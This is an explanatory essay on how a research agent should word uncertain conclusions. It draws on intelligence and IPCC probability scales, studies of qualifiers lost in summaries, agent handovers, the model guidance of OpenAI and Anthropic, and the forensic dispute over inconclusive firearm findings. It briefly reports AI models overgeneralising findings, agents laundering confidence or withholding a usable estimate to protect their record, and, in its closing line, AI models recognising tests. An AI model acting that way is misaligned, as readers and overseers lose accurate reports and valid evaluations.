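Hedged words mean different things to different people. Sherman Kent, who led the writing of US intelligence estimates, gave the classic example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, his office had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but found that an official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

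Readers can misinterpret probability words even when the words have official definitions. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, showed people in 24 countries sentences from the reports of the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science. The IPCC defines each of its probability words as a range of percentages, but readers tended to place them closer to 50% than the panel intended. They did better when the sentence gave the range next to the word. An agent should likewise put a number next to the word, as in "probably (about 70%)".

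### Qualifiers that disappear

A qualifier can also disappear when someone shortens the text. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared journal articles with the press releases and news stories about them. When a press release presented a correlation as a cause, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the press release was careful. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that careful wording in a press release mostly survives in the news.

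Language models may be worse at keeping qualifiers than people are. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for changes such as turning "the treatment was effective in this study" into "the treatment is effective". The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain broad generalisations, and most models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Newer models may do better, but many people now read research only through such summaries.

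If the second shop's manager reads a summary that omits the "70%", the shop switches and loses $8,000 on average. The first shop gains $1,600 from the qualified report. If there are equal numbers of readers like each manager, the qualified conclusion does more harm than good once more than one in five readers like the second shop's manager miss the qualifier.

A verdict of "inconclusive" is more robust to summarizing than a qualified conclusion, because a summary that keeps only the verdict also keeps the doubt. But a hurried manager could easily take "inconclusive" to mean "no effect", so the headline should state which question is open ("we can't yet tell whether the new page helps") instead of giving a one-word label.

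### Agents that pass on the answer without the doubt

When the next reader is another agent, the format may have no place to state uncertainty. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to pass on a search query. The agent might give one query a probability of 95%, or it might divide the probability among three, at 36%, 34% and 30%. In both cases it passes on only the top query, so the next agent receives the same text. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering, because an uncertain decision now looks like a reliable input.

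A research agent's verdict can lose its qualification in the same way. Suppose the agent is about 70% confident that there is an effect on sales, but enters only "yes" in a form field called "effect". A second agent that uses this field to plan next year's stock then plans for the extra sales as if they were certain.

Shi and colleagues report that several language models became less overconfident about another agent's output when they also received a signal of how uncertain it was. In another experiment, the small model Qwen-1.5B searched the web to answer each question 20 times, and the researchers labelled the model uncertain about a question if its answers differed in meaning. They then tried to recover that label from four kinds of handover: the answer alone, or the answer with a numerical score, a description of the doubt in words, or data from the model's internal activity. The handover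 that included the internal data worked best.

Agents should still use words. The internal data came from the same model whose behaviour defined the label, which gave this method an advantage. People also can't read such data, and the two agents would need compatible systems to exchange them. Shi and colleagues accept these limits and consider scores and written explanations useful when the risk is simple to state. In practice, the form should have separate fields for the verdict, its probability and the reason for doubt, and the second agent should reject the form if any of these is empty.

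The reason for doubt needs its own field because different doubts call for different actions, and a score of 70% doesn't distinguish between them. The second agent should ask the user if the question was ambiguous, but look for a third source if two disagree.

### Weak leads and many weak findings

Even readers who see a qualifier may give it little weight if the report offers only one lead. Suppose an engine has failed and there are five possible causes. Based on the evidence, a faulty fuel valve has a 30% probability of being the cause, and no other cause is above 20%. An engineer deciding which part to test first should know this. But an insurer deciding who pays for the damage might blame the valve's manufacturer because the report names no other possible cause, even though the valve probably didn't cause the failure.

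It helps to state the probability that the leading explanation is wrong, as in "The valve is the most likely single cause, but there is a 70% chance that the cause was something else." The agent can also list the rival explanations, as the NTSB did in 1992 when it left the cause of the Boeing 737 crash undetermined. And it can specify how the finding should be used, by writing that the evidence justifies testing the valve but not blaming it.

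Weak findings are also easy to combine wrongly. If a plan depends on three independent findings, each 70% likely to be true, the chance that all three hold is 34%. With ten such findings, it is below 3%. Even if each finding was accurately described as "probably" true, a reader who remembers ten of them that way will overestimate the plan's chance of success.

The opposite mistake is to count the same evidence several times. If five agents analyse the same checkout data and each reports a 70% probability that the page works, the probability stays at about 70%, because all five used data from the same visitors. But a reader who sees many findings marked "probably" may take them for a consensus. An agent should therefore name the data behind every qualified conclusion, so that a later reader can tell whether two findings are independent.

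### Which one to choose

The arguments against a qualified conclusion are mostly about careless readers and untested agents. A well-calibrated probability does careful readers no harm and may help them a lot. This suggests that the agent should choose the headline with careless readers and automatic summaries in mind, since they use only the headline. Whatever the headline is, the body should give careful readers the estimate, the direction of the evidence and any defensible probability.

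The headline should be a qualified conclusion if all of these hold:

- The agent, or the method it used, has a record on similar questions that supports the probability.
- At least one likely reader could reasonably act at that probability.
- Someone who missed the qualifier would do only limited or reversible harm.

The third condition clearly holds for the first shop's own report, because the owner can restore the old page in an afternoon. Waiting also has a downside, so "probably" is a better headline than "inconclusive". The same result needs more caution in a public database, because strangers and other agents will copy the conclusion without reading the rest.

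The headline should leave the question open if the probability depends on a guess about something the agent couldn't check, such as how many payments a broken log missed. It should also do so if the leading explanation is less than 50% likely, or if a firm-looking answer would stop people from collecting evidence they could easily get. An inconclusive report is harder to criticise, but that is a bad reason to write one. An agent that writes "more research is needed" when it has a usable 70% estimate protects its own record by withholding information from the reader.

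### Scales of confidence wording

Several professions have agreed on fixed wording, which a research agent could borrow. The IPCC and the US intelligence agencies both translate probabilities into words, but not the same words:

| Probability | IPCC | US intelligence (Directive 203) |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Extremely likely | Almost certain |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely |
| 70% | Likely | Likely |
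| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| 50% | About as likely as not | Roughly even chance |
| 40% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |
| 25% | Unlikely | Unlikely |

An intelligence analyst would call a 60% result "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". Language models are trained on both kinds of report, so "likely" in a model's writing could have either field's meaning, which is another reason to state the number.

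GRADE, the system that many medical guideline panels use, rates the quality of evidence, which it calls certainty, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as a risk of bias, results that disagree, a study population unlike the patients in question, a wide confidence interval, or signs that negative studies went unpublished. GRADE also includes suggested wording for each level. Reviewers write that a drug "reduces" pain when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate, and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. At the lowest level, they write that the evidence is very uncertain.

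A research agent needs to distinguish the probability of a conclusion from the quality of the evidence for it. A 50% probability can come from a long record in which half of all similar pages worked, or from knowing nothing about the page. Another week of data should barely change the estimate in the first case but could change it a lot in the second. The IPCC therefore has a separate scale for confidence, based on the amount and agreement of the evidence, and tells its authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Directive 203 also separates the two, and forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

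An agent could follow this advice with two sentences: "The page probably brings a worthwhile gain (about 70%). This figure comes from one month of data with a reliable payment log." Forensic scientists use a different kind of scale to rate how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another.

### What an inconclusive report should contain

If the agent leaves the question open, the reader still needs something to work with. Four things belong in the report:

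- What the evidence establishes: This includes what it rules out. A test that can't confirm a gain may still exclude a large loss.
- What is missing: The agent should separate too little evidence from conflicting evidence, and both from evidence that exists but that it couldn't get.
- Which way the evidence leans: If there is a lean, the agent gives its size and names the main rival explanation. If there is none, the agent should write that too, or readers will look for one.
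- What would settle the matter: The agent names the data or experiment, the result that would point each way, and roughly what it would cost.

The last item is probably the most useful and the easiest to fake. "Further research is needed" fits every open question. Someone can act on a statement specific to the question, such as "If the payment provider's records show that fewer than half of these visitors paid, the gain is too small." Directive 203 similarly requires analysts to identify signs that would change how uncertain a judgement is.

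### One paragraph in three versions

Suppose an agent tested the checkout page on about 5,300 visitors in each group and wrote this:

> The new checkout page increases completed payments by 2.5 percentage points. The result is statistically significant (p = 0.01) and confirms that the redesign works. We recommend rolling it out to all visitors.

The owner had asked for a gain of at least 2 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 4.4, so the p-value shows only that a gain of zero fits the data poorly. If no size of gain was more plausible than another before the test, the probability that the true gain reaches 2 points is about 70%. With a sound log and random assignment, the agent could write a qualified conclusion:

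> The new page probably brings the gain you asked for (about a 70% chance). Of every 100 visitors who reached the checkout, about 2.5 more paid with the new page than with the old one, and the data fit a true gain of 0.6 to 4.4. A loss is very unlikely. If you can easily switch back, this is enough to go ahead. If a switch would be hard to reverse, it would be better to run the test for longer.

Now suppose that the log is not sound. It has no payment record for a further 6% of the visitors to the new page, mostly after the page crashed, while the records for the old page are complete. The 70% no longer means much, because it assumes that these visitors paid as often as the others. The agent should then report the question as open:

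> We can't yet tell whether the new page brings the gain you asked for. With the old page, 50% of visitors paid, and that figure is reliable. With the new page, 52.5% of the recorded visitors paid, but the log lost about 340 others, mostly after crashes. The new page did 0.7 points worse than the old one if none of them paid, and 5.4 points better if all of them did. The first case is closer to what we would expect after a crash. Your payment provider should have the missing records. We suggest requesting them before you decide, and fixing the crashes in any case.

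The inconclusive version is the longest and gives the owner two things to do. The overclaiming version would have hidden the crashes and the missing records.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers' published guidance on how their models should behave also covers uncertainty. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its guidance, the Model Spec, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values. One of these is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

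The first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. A hedged answer is therefore better than none if it turns out to be right, and worse if it turns out to be wrong. The ranking doesn't show how much better or worse, so a model can't use it to decide how sure it must be before it hedges instead of abstaining. It can decide that by considering how much a wrong answer would harm the user compared with no answer.

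The October 2025 version illustrates both mistakes with requests for advice. A user who gets dizzy on standing up asks what is wrong. OpenAI (2025) counts the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation, and approves a reply that names this as the typical cause, mentions others and explains when to see a doctor. Another user asks whether to buy a certain stock. A reply that is little more than a disclaimer is also a violation. The approved reply declines to give direct advice but offers general guidance and arguments for and against buying it. These examples concern medical and financial advice, but a research agent can make the same two mistakes.

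OpenAI made further changes in August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The guidance on premises is relevant when a user asks an agent to explain why the new page raised sales, although nobody has shown that it did.

Such norms may not constrain a model much. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec made expressing uncertainty a guideline, as Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes guidelines as weak defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction, and finds the October 2026 version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. If a default like this still covers uncertainty, a prompt that asks for a "compelling" finding might override it. OpenAI also acknowledges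 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats calibration as part of honesty. It says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant, and should not convey a belief with more or less confidence than it has. By this standard, calling a well-supported result "inconclusive" to be safe is a failure of honesty, just as overclaiming is. The constitution also says Claude should, like a good professional, be honest about what it did and didn't do and how confident it is in its conclusions.

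Under the constitution, Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and should generally avoid being deliberately vague, though it may openly decline to answer. The same distinction separates a good inconclusive report from an evasive one. "The log lost 340 payment records, so we can't tell" is a clear statement about the evidence. "The results are mixed and should be interpreted with caution" could describe almost any analysis, and the shop owner would not learn from it that the page had been crashing.

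## The forensic dispute over counting inconclusive findings

An analyst who reports hard cases as inconclusive makes fewer mistakes, so anyone who judges analysts by their error rate must decide how to count inconclusive findings. Forensic scientists have argued over this for years, mostly about the examiners who link bullets to guns. In that field, the choice of counting method can move an error rate from under 1% to over 60%.

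Courts consider error rates when deciding whether a jury may hear forensic evidence, and jurors tend to trust the evidence they hear. The writer David Epstein sat on the jury at a 2009 trial in Brooklyn where an examiner gave the impression that a mismatch was nearly impossible. Epstein (2020) recalls that the defence did not contest this and no juror asked about it during deliberations.

### How examiners compare bullets

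When a gun fires, its hard metal parts scratch and stamp the softer metal of the bullet and the cartridge case, the shell that holds the gunpowder. An examiner compares a bullet from the crime scene with one fired from the suspect's gun. In *Bowling with Bumper Rails*, a sharp critique of the field, Gutierrez (2024) describes two stages. The examiner first checks features that the manufacturer chose, such as the calibre and the number of grooves in the barrel. If these differ, the suspect's gun did not fire the crime-scene bullet. If they agree, many guns of the same model could still have fired it, so the examiner uses a microscope to compare the tiny marks left by random flaws in the metal.

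The examiner then reports one of three conclusions:

- Identification: The same gun fired both bullets.
- Exclusion (firearms examiners call it "elimination"): Different guns fired them.
- Inconclusive: The examiner can't tell. The standard American scale divides this answer into leaning towards identification, neutral, and leaning towards exclusion.

The scale gives no number for how much agreement is enough. Some laboratories, including the FBI's, forbid examiners to exclude a gun based on the tiny marks alone unless they have a gun of that make and model to test. An examiner there may see clearly different scratches and still have to report "inconclusive".

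In a real case, nobody knows for certain which gun fired the bullet. Researchers therefore estimate error rates with black-box studies, in which they fire bullets from known guns, send them to examiners and compare the answers with the truth. They don't ask how the examiners reached their answers.

Early studies were easy because every questioned bullet had a match in the set. *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) mentions one in which examiners left only 8 of 7,605 bullets unmatched. A small 2012 study didn't guarantee a match, but many participants apparently still assumed there was one. Of their 53 firm answers about bullets from different guns, 21 were false identifications. Similarly, Zhang and Li's agents picked the last gene on a list because one of the options had to be right.

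### One set of answers, three error rates

Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs of bullets from different guns. They report 10 false identifications, 650 exclusions and 340 inconclusives. The error rate then depends on what the 340 count as:

| Inconclusives | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as correct | 10 / 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 10 / 660 | 1.5% |
| Count as errors | 350 / 1,000 | 35% |

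Most published studies use the first method, though not all of the researchers would describe it that way. In a study of handwriting, examiners wrongly attributed two samples to the same writer in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) objected that the total included inconclusives, which in effect counted them as correct. Without them, the rate was 3.6%. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered that inconclusives in their study counted as neither errors nor correct answers, since they did not raise the rate of correct answers. That is true, but an examiner can still lower the published error rate by answering "inconclusive" more often.

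The example of 1,000 pairs closely follows a real study published in 2014 by the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory, in which 218 examiners made 3,270 comparisons of cartridge cases. The estimated rate of false identifications was 0.94%, and examiners called 34% of the different-gun comparisons inconclusive.

The FBI and the Ames Laboratory then ran a larger and harder study. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, report 8,640 comparisons by 173 volunteers. The researchers used steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly, and mostly guns whose key parts had come off the production line one after another. Dorfman and Valliant recalculated the error rates in each of the three ways:

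| | Inconclusives count as correct | Left out | Count as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, different guns | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66.2% |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51.5% |
| Bullets, same gun | 2.9% | 3.7% | 23.4% |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 1.8% | 2.3% | 25.6% |

Monson and colleagues suggest that their rates may be an upper bound for casework, because real evidence is usually easier to compare. This is plausible if examiners are as ready to call a comparison inconclusive in casework as they were in the study, but whether they are is one of the main points in dispute.

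### Whether an inconclusive can be an error

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in *(Mis)use of Scientific Measurements in Forensic Science* (2020) that some inconclusives are errors. They point out that an examiner who called every pair inconclusive would get a perfect score under the usual count. In their view, "inconclusive" is a mistake when the marks are clear enough for an identification, and the only right answer when the marks are too poor. An identification from poor marks is a mistake even if the same gun fired both bullets. To decide which pairs have clear enough marks, they would ask a panel of experts in advance or go by what most examiners in the study answered.

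Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2021), in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle*, reject counting inconclusive findings as errors. An error is a mismatch between what someone asserts and what is true. Either one gun fired both bullets or two guns did, and an examiner who reports "inconclusive" has asserted neither. They write that calling this an error is "a contradiction in terms". They add that an examiner who never reached a conclusion would soon be out of business, so a perfect score earned that way is not a realistic threat. But they concede that milder overuse also lowers the error rate.

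They also object to using a vote as the standard, because an examiner who correctly identifies a gun would be marked wrong whenever most colleagues had answered "inconclusive". Dror and Scurich accept this result because they care whether the examiner's answer was justified. But a majority can also be wrong. Monson and colleagues cite a study of palm prints in which examiners reported an identification 45 times when the consensus was exclusion, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

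Dror and Scurich seem right that a lucky guess is a fault, but a vote is a poor way to detect it because it mostly measures what examiners usually do.

One can also accept that inconclusives are not errors and still hold them against an examiner. If two guns fired the bullets and the examiner reports "inconclusive", the report is not false, but the defendant has lost evidence that could help prove innocence. Chow's rule covers this case because it assigns inconclusives their own penalty without counting them as errors. Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019), in *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said*, use decision theory of this kind to defend inconclusives, which are often the best choice if a false identification would be very harmful.

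Biedermann and Kotsoglou also conclude that examiners shouldn't make this choice at all, because it depends on how bad each mistake would be, which is for the court to judge. Examiners should instead report how strongly the marks support one explanation over the other.

### Cautious and bold examiners

Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler (2022) also hold that inconclusives are not errors, and they argue from signal detection theory. The theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they demand before committing to an answer. *How to make better forensic decisions* applies it to examiners who compare bullets. An examiner answers "identification" if the similarity between two bullets is above an upper threshold, "exclusion" if it is below a lower one, and "inconclusive" if it is in between.

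For example, suppose we could score similarity so that same-gun pairs average +1 and different-gun pairs average −1, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Two examiners see the same scores. The bold one makes an identification above 0.25 and an exclusion below −0.25, while the cautious one waits for scores beyond 1 and −1. On different-gun pairs, they would do as follows:

| | Inconclusive | False identifications, all pairs | False identifications, firm answers only |
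|---|---|---|---|
| Bold examiner | 12% | 10.6% | 12.0% |
| Cautious examiner | 48% | 2.3% | 4.4% |

The two examiners are equally good at telling bullets apart, but the cautious examiner's published error rate is less than a quarter of the bold one's. Leaving out inconclusive findings narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the cautious examiner has avoided deciding on the pairs that most often lead to errors.

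This supports Arkes and Koehler in one respect, because the cautious examiner has not misjudged anything and has only demanded more evidence. But it also shows why a low error rate means little without the rate of inconclusives. *A call for open science in forensics* makes this criticism of the FBI–Ames study, where examiners called well over 40% of comparisons inconclusive and each set their own thresholds.

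An examiner's thresholds and impressions apparently change over time, although the model assumes they stay the same. In the FBI–Ames study, some examiners later received the same items again without knowing it. According to Dorfman and Valliant, they chose the same category as before for 79% of the same-gun bullets and 65% of the different-gun ones. At least some inconclusive findings therefore depend on when the examiner compares the bullets, as well as on the bullets themselves.

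### Inconclusives as missing answers

Dorfman and Valliant, survey statisticians by background, compare inconclusives to questions that people skip in a survey. If a third of the people in a poll won't say how they will vote, the pollster can't assume that they would vote like everyone else, because they may have skipped the question to avoid giving an unpopular answer. Examiners in a study may similarly call a comparison inconclusive because a wrong answer would embarrass their profession. On this view, inconclusives can make the error rate unreliable even if they aren't errors.

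This comparison turns the dispute into a question about what the examiners would have answered instead of "inconclusive". In the FBI–Ames study, they called 1,861 different-gun bullet comparisons inconclusive. If they would have called 5% of those identifications in casework, the false identification rate would be 4.0% instead of 0.7%. They reported leaning towards identification in 268 of the 1,861, and if all 268 had become identifications, the rate would be about 10%. Nobody knows whether either figure is realistic, so Dorfman and Valliant give only the bounds, 0.7% and 66.2%.

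The study also lost many of its examiners. Of the 256 who received a first packet, 32% reported no results, and another 32% dropped out before finishing all six packets. The study's official report attributed this largely to busy schedules, but weaker examiners may have been more likely to quit. That would matter a great deal because a few examiners made many of the errors. According to *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), an early version of the results, 13 examiners made 54 of the 112 false identifications and false exclusions.

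The upper bound of 66.2% is surely too pessimistic, because it assumes that examiners would have made a false identification on every pair they found inconclusive. But a court that hears only "0.7%" isn't told that two thirds of the answers were inconclusive.

### What an inconclusive reveals about the gun

If examiners used "inconclusive" equally often for both kinds of pair, the answer would reveal nothing about whether the guns were the same. Usually they don't. Suppose they leave open 20% of same-gun pairs and 34% of different-gun pairs. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second:

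0.20 / 0.34 = 0.59

A ratio below 1 is evidence for different guns. If one gun and two guns were equally likely beforehand, an examiner's report of "inconclusive" lowers the probability of a single gun from 50% to 37%.

Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2021), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, re-examined several firearms studies and found that examiners in some regions left different-gun comparisons open more often than same-gun ones. They also found stark differences between regions in how often examiners leave a comparison open. CSAFE, the American research centre where they did the work, explains that examiners seem more willing to make an identification than an exclusion when the evidence is about equally strong. The pattern was extreme in the original Ames study. Each examiner had five same-gun and ten different-gun comparisons, so the published percentages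 imply that examiners left open about 1% of the same-gun comparisons and 34% of the different-gun ones.

The full counts that Monson and colleagues published allow the same calculation for every answer on the scale:

| Examiner's answer | Same-gun bullets | Different-gun bullets | Likelihood ratio, bullets | Likelihood ratio, cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 76.6% | 0.7% | 109 | 81 |
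| Inconclusive, leaning to identification | 9.0% | 9.4% | 0.96 | 2.0 |
| Inconclusive, neutral | 8.9% | 29.8% | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Inconclusive, leaning to exclusion | 2.6% | 26.2% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Exclusion | 2.9% | 33.8% | 0.09 | 0.04 |

For bullets, an inconclusive answer that supposedly leaned towards identification was no evidence that the same gun had fired them. The "neutral" answer favoured different guns by more than three to one, and "leaning to exclusion" was almost as strong as an exclusion. A juror would probably take "inconclusive" to mean that the bullet is not evidence either way, and some prosecutors present it as a sign of guilt. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, also found that inconclusive findings predicted different guns, and they urge prosecutors to disclose such findings to the defence.

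According to CSAFE's summary, Hofmann and colleagues proposed that studies treat inconclusives as exclusions and report separate error rates for the examiner and for the process as a whole. Treating inconclusives as exclusions fits the bullet data fairly well, but it would be a bad rule for fingerprints, where the pattern is reversed. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, compared the FBI–Ames bullet data with a large fingerprint study from 2011, including items that examiners had rejected as unsuitable. Examiners were a third as likely to reach no conclusion for same-source bullets as for different-source ones, but 2.2 times as likely for same-source fingerprints as for different-source ones.

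We therefore have to work out what "inconclusive" means from the record of the examiners who use it. But the ratios in the table are averages over clear and poor marks. Alex Biedermann objects that they measure the value of the examiner's conclusion, not of the marks. An "identification" has the same ratio whether the examiner saw an excellent set of scratches or a barely adequate one.

Biedermann wants examiners to report a likelihood ratio for the marks themselves. Dorfman and Valliant show how that might work with an invented example. A machine scores the similarity of two bullets from 0 to 1. Researchers fire many bullets from guns of that type and record how often each score occurs for same-gun and different-gun pairs. A score of 0.8 might be 4,000 times as common among same-gun pairs, and a score of 0.275 might be 3,000 times as common among different-gun pairs. Around 0.535, the two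 are equally common. Anyone who still wants three categories can call a score inconclusive if it is less than 8 times as common in either group as in the other, which in this example means scores from 0.46 to 0.61.

The court would then learn how strong the evidence is, and nobody would have to argue over how to count inconclusive findings. This requires very many test shots for each type of gun and ammunition, so laboratories can't yet do it in general. However, on one type of mark from one model of gun, an algorithm reached a conclusion on every comparison and was wrong 1.25% of the time, while examiners judged 28% of a subset of the same comparisons inconclusive.

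### Hard items and reluctant examiners

An examiner may answer "inconclusive" because nobody could resolve that pair of items or because that examiner rarely gives a definite answer. Luby and Kadane estimate how much each contributes. They start with two hypothetical studies in which eight examiners judge the same four pairs and 25% of the answers are inconclusive. In the first, the inconclusive answers are due to the examiners, since two of them answer "inconclusive" every time and the other six never do. In the second, they are due to a single pair, which all eight examiners call inconclusive while resolving the other three.

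Real studies fall in between. Luby and Kadane calculate how much the rate of inconclusives varies from examiner to examiner and how much it varies from pair to pair. They then attribute this share of the inconclusives to the examiners:

share = *V*<sub>examiners</sub> / (*V*<sub>examiners</sub> + *V*<sub>pairs</sub>)

where *V* is the variance. In the first imaginary study the share is 1, and in the second it is 0.

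Some examiners in the real studies received harder pairs than others. To correct for this, Luby and Kadane borrow a model from school testing. Each examiner *i* has a tendency θ<sub>*i*</sub> to give firm answers, each pair *j* has an ease ζ<sub>*j*</sub>, and the probability of a firm answer is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>*i*</sub> + ζ<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>)

They take the two variances from this model, add the share of inconclusives attributed to examiners to the ordinary errors, and call the result a failure rate. The figures for bullets below cover only examiners who made at least one exclusion based on the tiny marks.

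| | Share due to examiners | Reported error rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, same source | 7% | 7.5% | 10.6% |
| Fingerprints, different sources | 20% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| Bullets, same gun | 37% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| Bullets, different guns | 87% | 0.8% | 50.7% |

Fingerprint examiners mostly agreed on which prints were too poor to judge, but firearms examiners did not agree on which comparisons were inconclusive. Some called none inconclusive, others called more than 90% inconclusive, and very few pairs got the same response from everyone.

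The method misses habits that all examiners share. Some examiners in the bullet study never excluded a gun on the basis of the tiny marks, perhaps because their laboratories forbid it. They called nearly every different-gun pair inconclusive, so their answers hardly varied from one examiner to another. As a result, the simple calculation attributed only 25% of their inconclusives to the examiners, while the model attributed 99.5%. Neither figure is reliable for that group, because the two versions of the method disagree so much.

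In *‘Inconclusives’*, a commentary published in April 2026, Biedermann welcomes the attention to individual examiners but objects to some of the concepts. One objection is that "inconclusive" is something an examiner says, so a pair of bullets can be hard to judge but not inconclusive. This is partly a matter of wording, since the model already has a separate term for how easy a pair is to judge. A more serious objection is that if no single inconclusive is an error, it is unclear how a share of them can become "potential errors" when added up, or what a judge should do with a failure rate of 50.7%.

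The variance shows that examiners disagree, but not who is right. The examiner who calls 90% of the pairs inconclusive might be the only one who respects the limits of the evidence. It therefore seems safer to read the share as a measure of how much the answer depends on which examiner gets the case, which a defendant would want to know.

Another, simpler check is whether the examiner followed the laboratory's rules. In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Swofford and colleagues (2024) call this "method conformance" and distinguish it from "method performance", which is how well the method separates same-source from different-source pairs. They consider error rates unsuitable for measuring performance when examiners can give more than two answers.

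The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint* adopted this view in April 2024. It recommends that laboratories publish two tables, one that compares every kind of answer with the truth and one that shows how often examiners agree with each other. The complaint concerned Nanon Williams, whom a jury convicted of murder in 1995 after an examiner testified that there was "no way in the world" another man's gun had fired a certain bullet. Later tests showed that it had. No error rate from a study would have revealed that the examiner named the bullet's calibre without first looking at it under a microscope.

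### Examiners who knew it was a test

The low error rates found in studies apply to casework only if examiners behave the same way in both. Dror and Scurich suspected that examiners report more inconclusive findings when they are being tested. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, a 2022 survey by Scurich and colleagues, found that examiners estimated about 20% of their cases end as inconclusive, while the rate in some studies is above 50%. This gap is weak evidence for the suspicion, because the FBI–Ames comparisons were unusually hard and the participants had no gun to test. The survey's volunteers were also describing their own work from memory, as the paper acknowledges.

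Better evidence would come from tests that examiners can't recognise. Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has slipped mock cases into its ordinary casework. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (March 2026) reports that the laboratory gave examiners a gift card for spotting a mock case and charged them a dollar for wrongly suspecting a real one, and one examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old.

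In 2025, Scurich and colleagues at the laboratory published an analysis of disguised test cases. Examiners were 43.5% more likely to report "inconclusive" when they recognized a case as a test. Scurich called this "direct proof" that examiners behave differently when tested. Dror went further and wrote that the data refute "the validity of the entire enterprise" of black-box studies.

Others disputed the analysis. Max Guyll, who led the 2023 study of cartridge cases, told Undark that several issues prevent anyone from drawing firm conclusions from these data. The forensic scientist Todd Weller complained that the paper quotes his testimony without important context, and that one laboratory's tests are not comparable with national studies. The journal's editor confirmed that the journal had opened an investigation into concerns about the paper. Undark reported no outcome. Scurich thought the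 criticisms had little substance, but did not answer a question about the investigation.

The data can't support a claim as strong as Dror's even if the analysis is sound. Only three of eleven examiners recognised any tests, and those three may be unusual. The tests they recognised weren't a random selection either. Whatever gave a mock case away, such as an odd gun or a suspiciously clean bullet, may also have made the comparison harder or easier. Peter Stout, who runs the laboratory and worked on the paper, thinks something different happens when examiners know about a test, but warns that the results may not apply to other examiners. It is fair to conclude that examiners probably report more inconclusive findings when they recognise a test, but the evidence comes from one small group.

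The wider dispute is unsettled. The statistician Maria Cuellar reviewed 28 validation studies with colleagues and considers all of them invalid. She told Undark that the problem is not knowing how bad the error rates are. *The Neglected Error* (2024) adds that inconclusives can hide false exclusions as well as false identifications. Alicia Carriquiry, who co-wrote the regional comparison, agrees that the error rates are unknown but doesn't regard the field as junk science, because good microscopes and statistical methods get results from the marks. Judges are also divided. According to Gutierrez, at least six had barred examiners from testifying about which gun fired a bullet by August 2024, while many others still allowed it.

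### What applies outside forensics

Anyone measuring an analyst's error rate can avoid most of the dispute by publishing the full table of verdicts against true answers, which lets readers count the inconclusives differently if they want to. For different-gun bullets in the FBI–Ames study, examiners reached a definite verdict in 35% of comparisons (coverage), and 2.0% of those verdicts were wrong (selective risk). Those two numbers are more informative than any single error rate.

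The owner of the online shop could also use such a table to interpret an inconclusive verdict. If an analyst has reported "inconclusive" for 20% of the pages that worked and 34% of those that didn't, the same verdict on a new page is mild evidence against it. This applies only to that analyst, because another may show the opposite pattern, as the fingerprint examiners did.

To tell whether inconclusive findings come from hard questions or reluctant analysts, someone has to give the same cases to several analysts. Some of those cases should look like ordinary work, because analysts can recognise tests. The same applies to AI models, which can also recognise tests.

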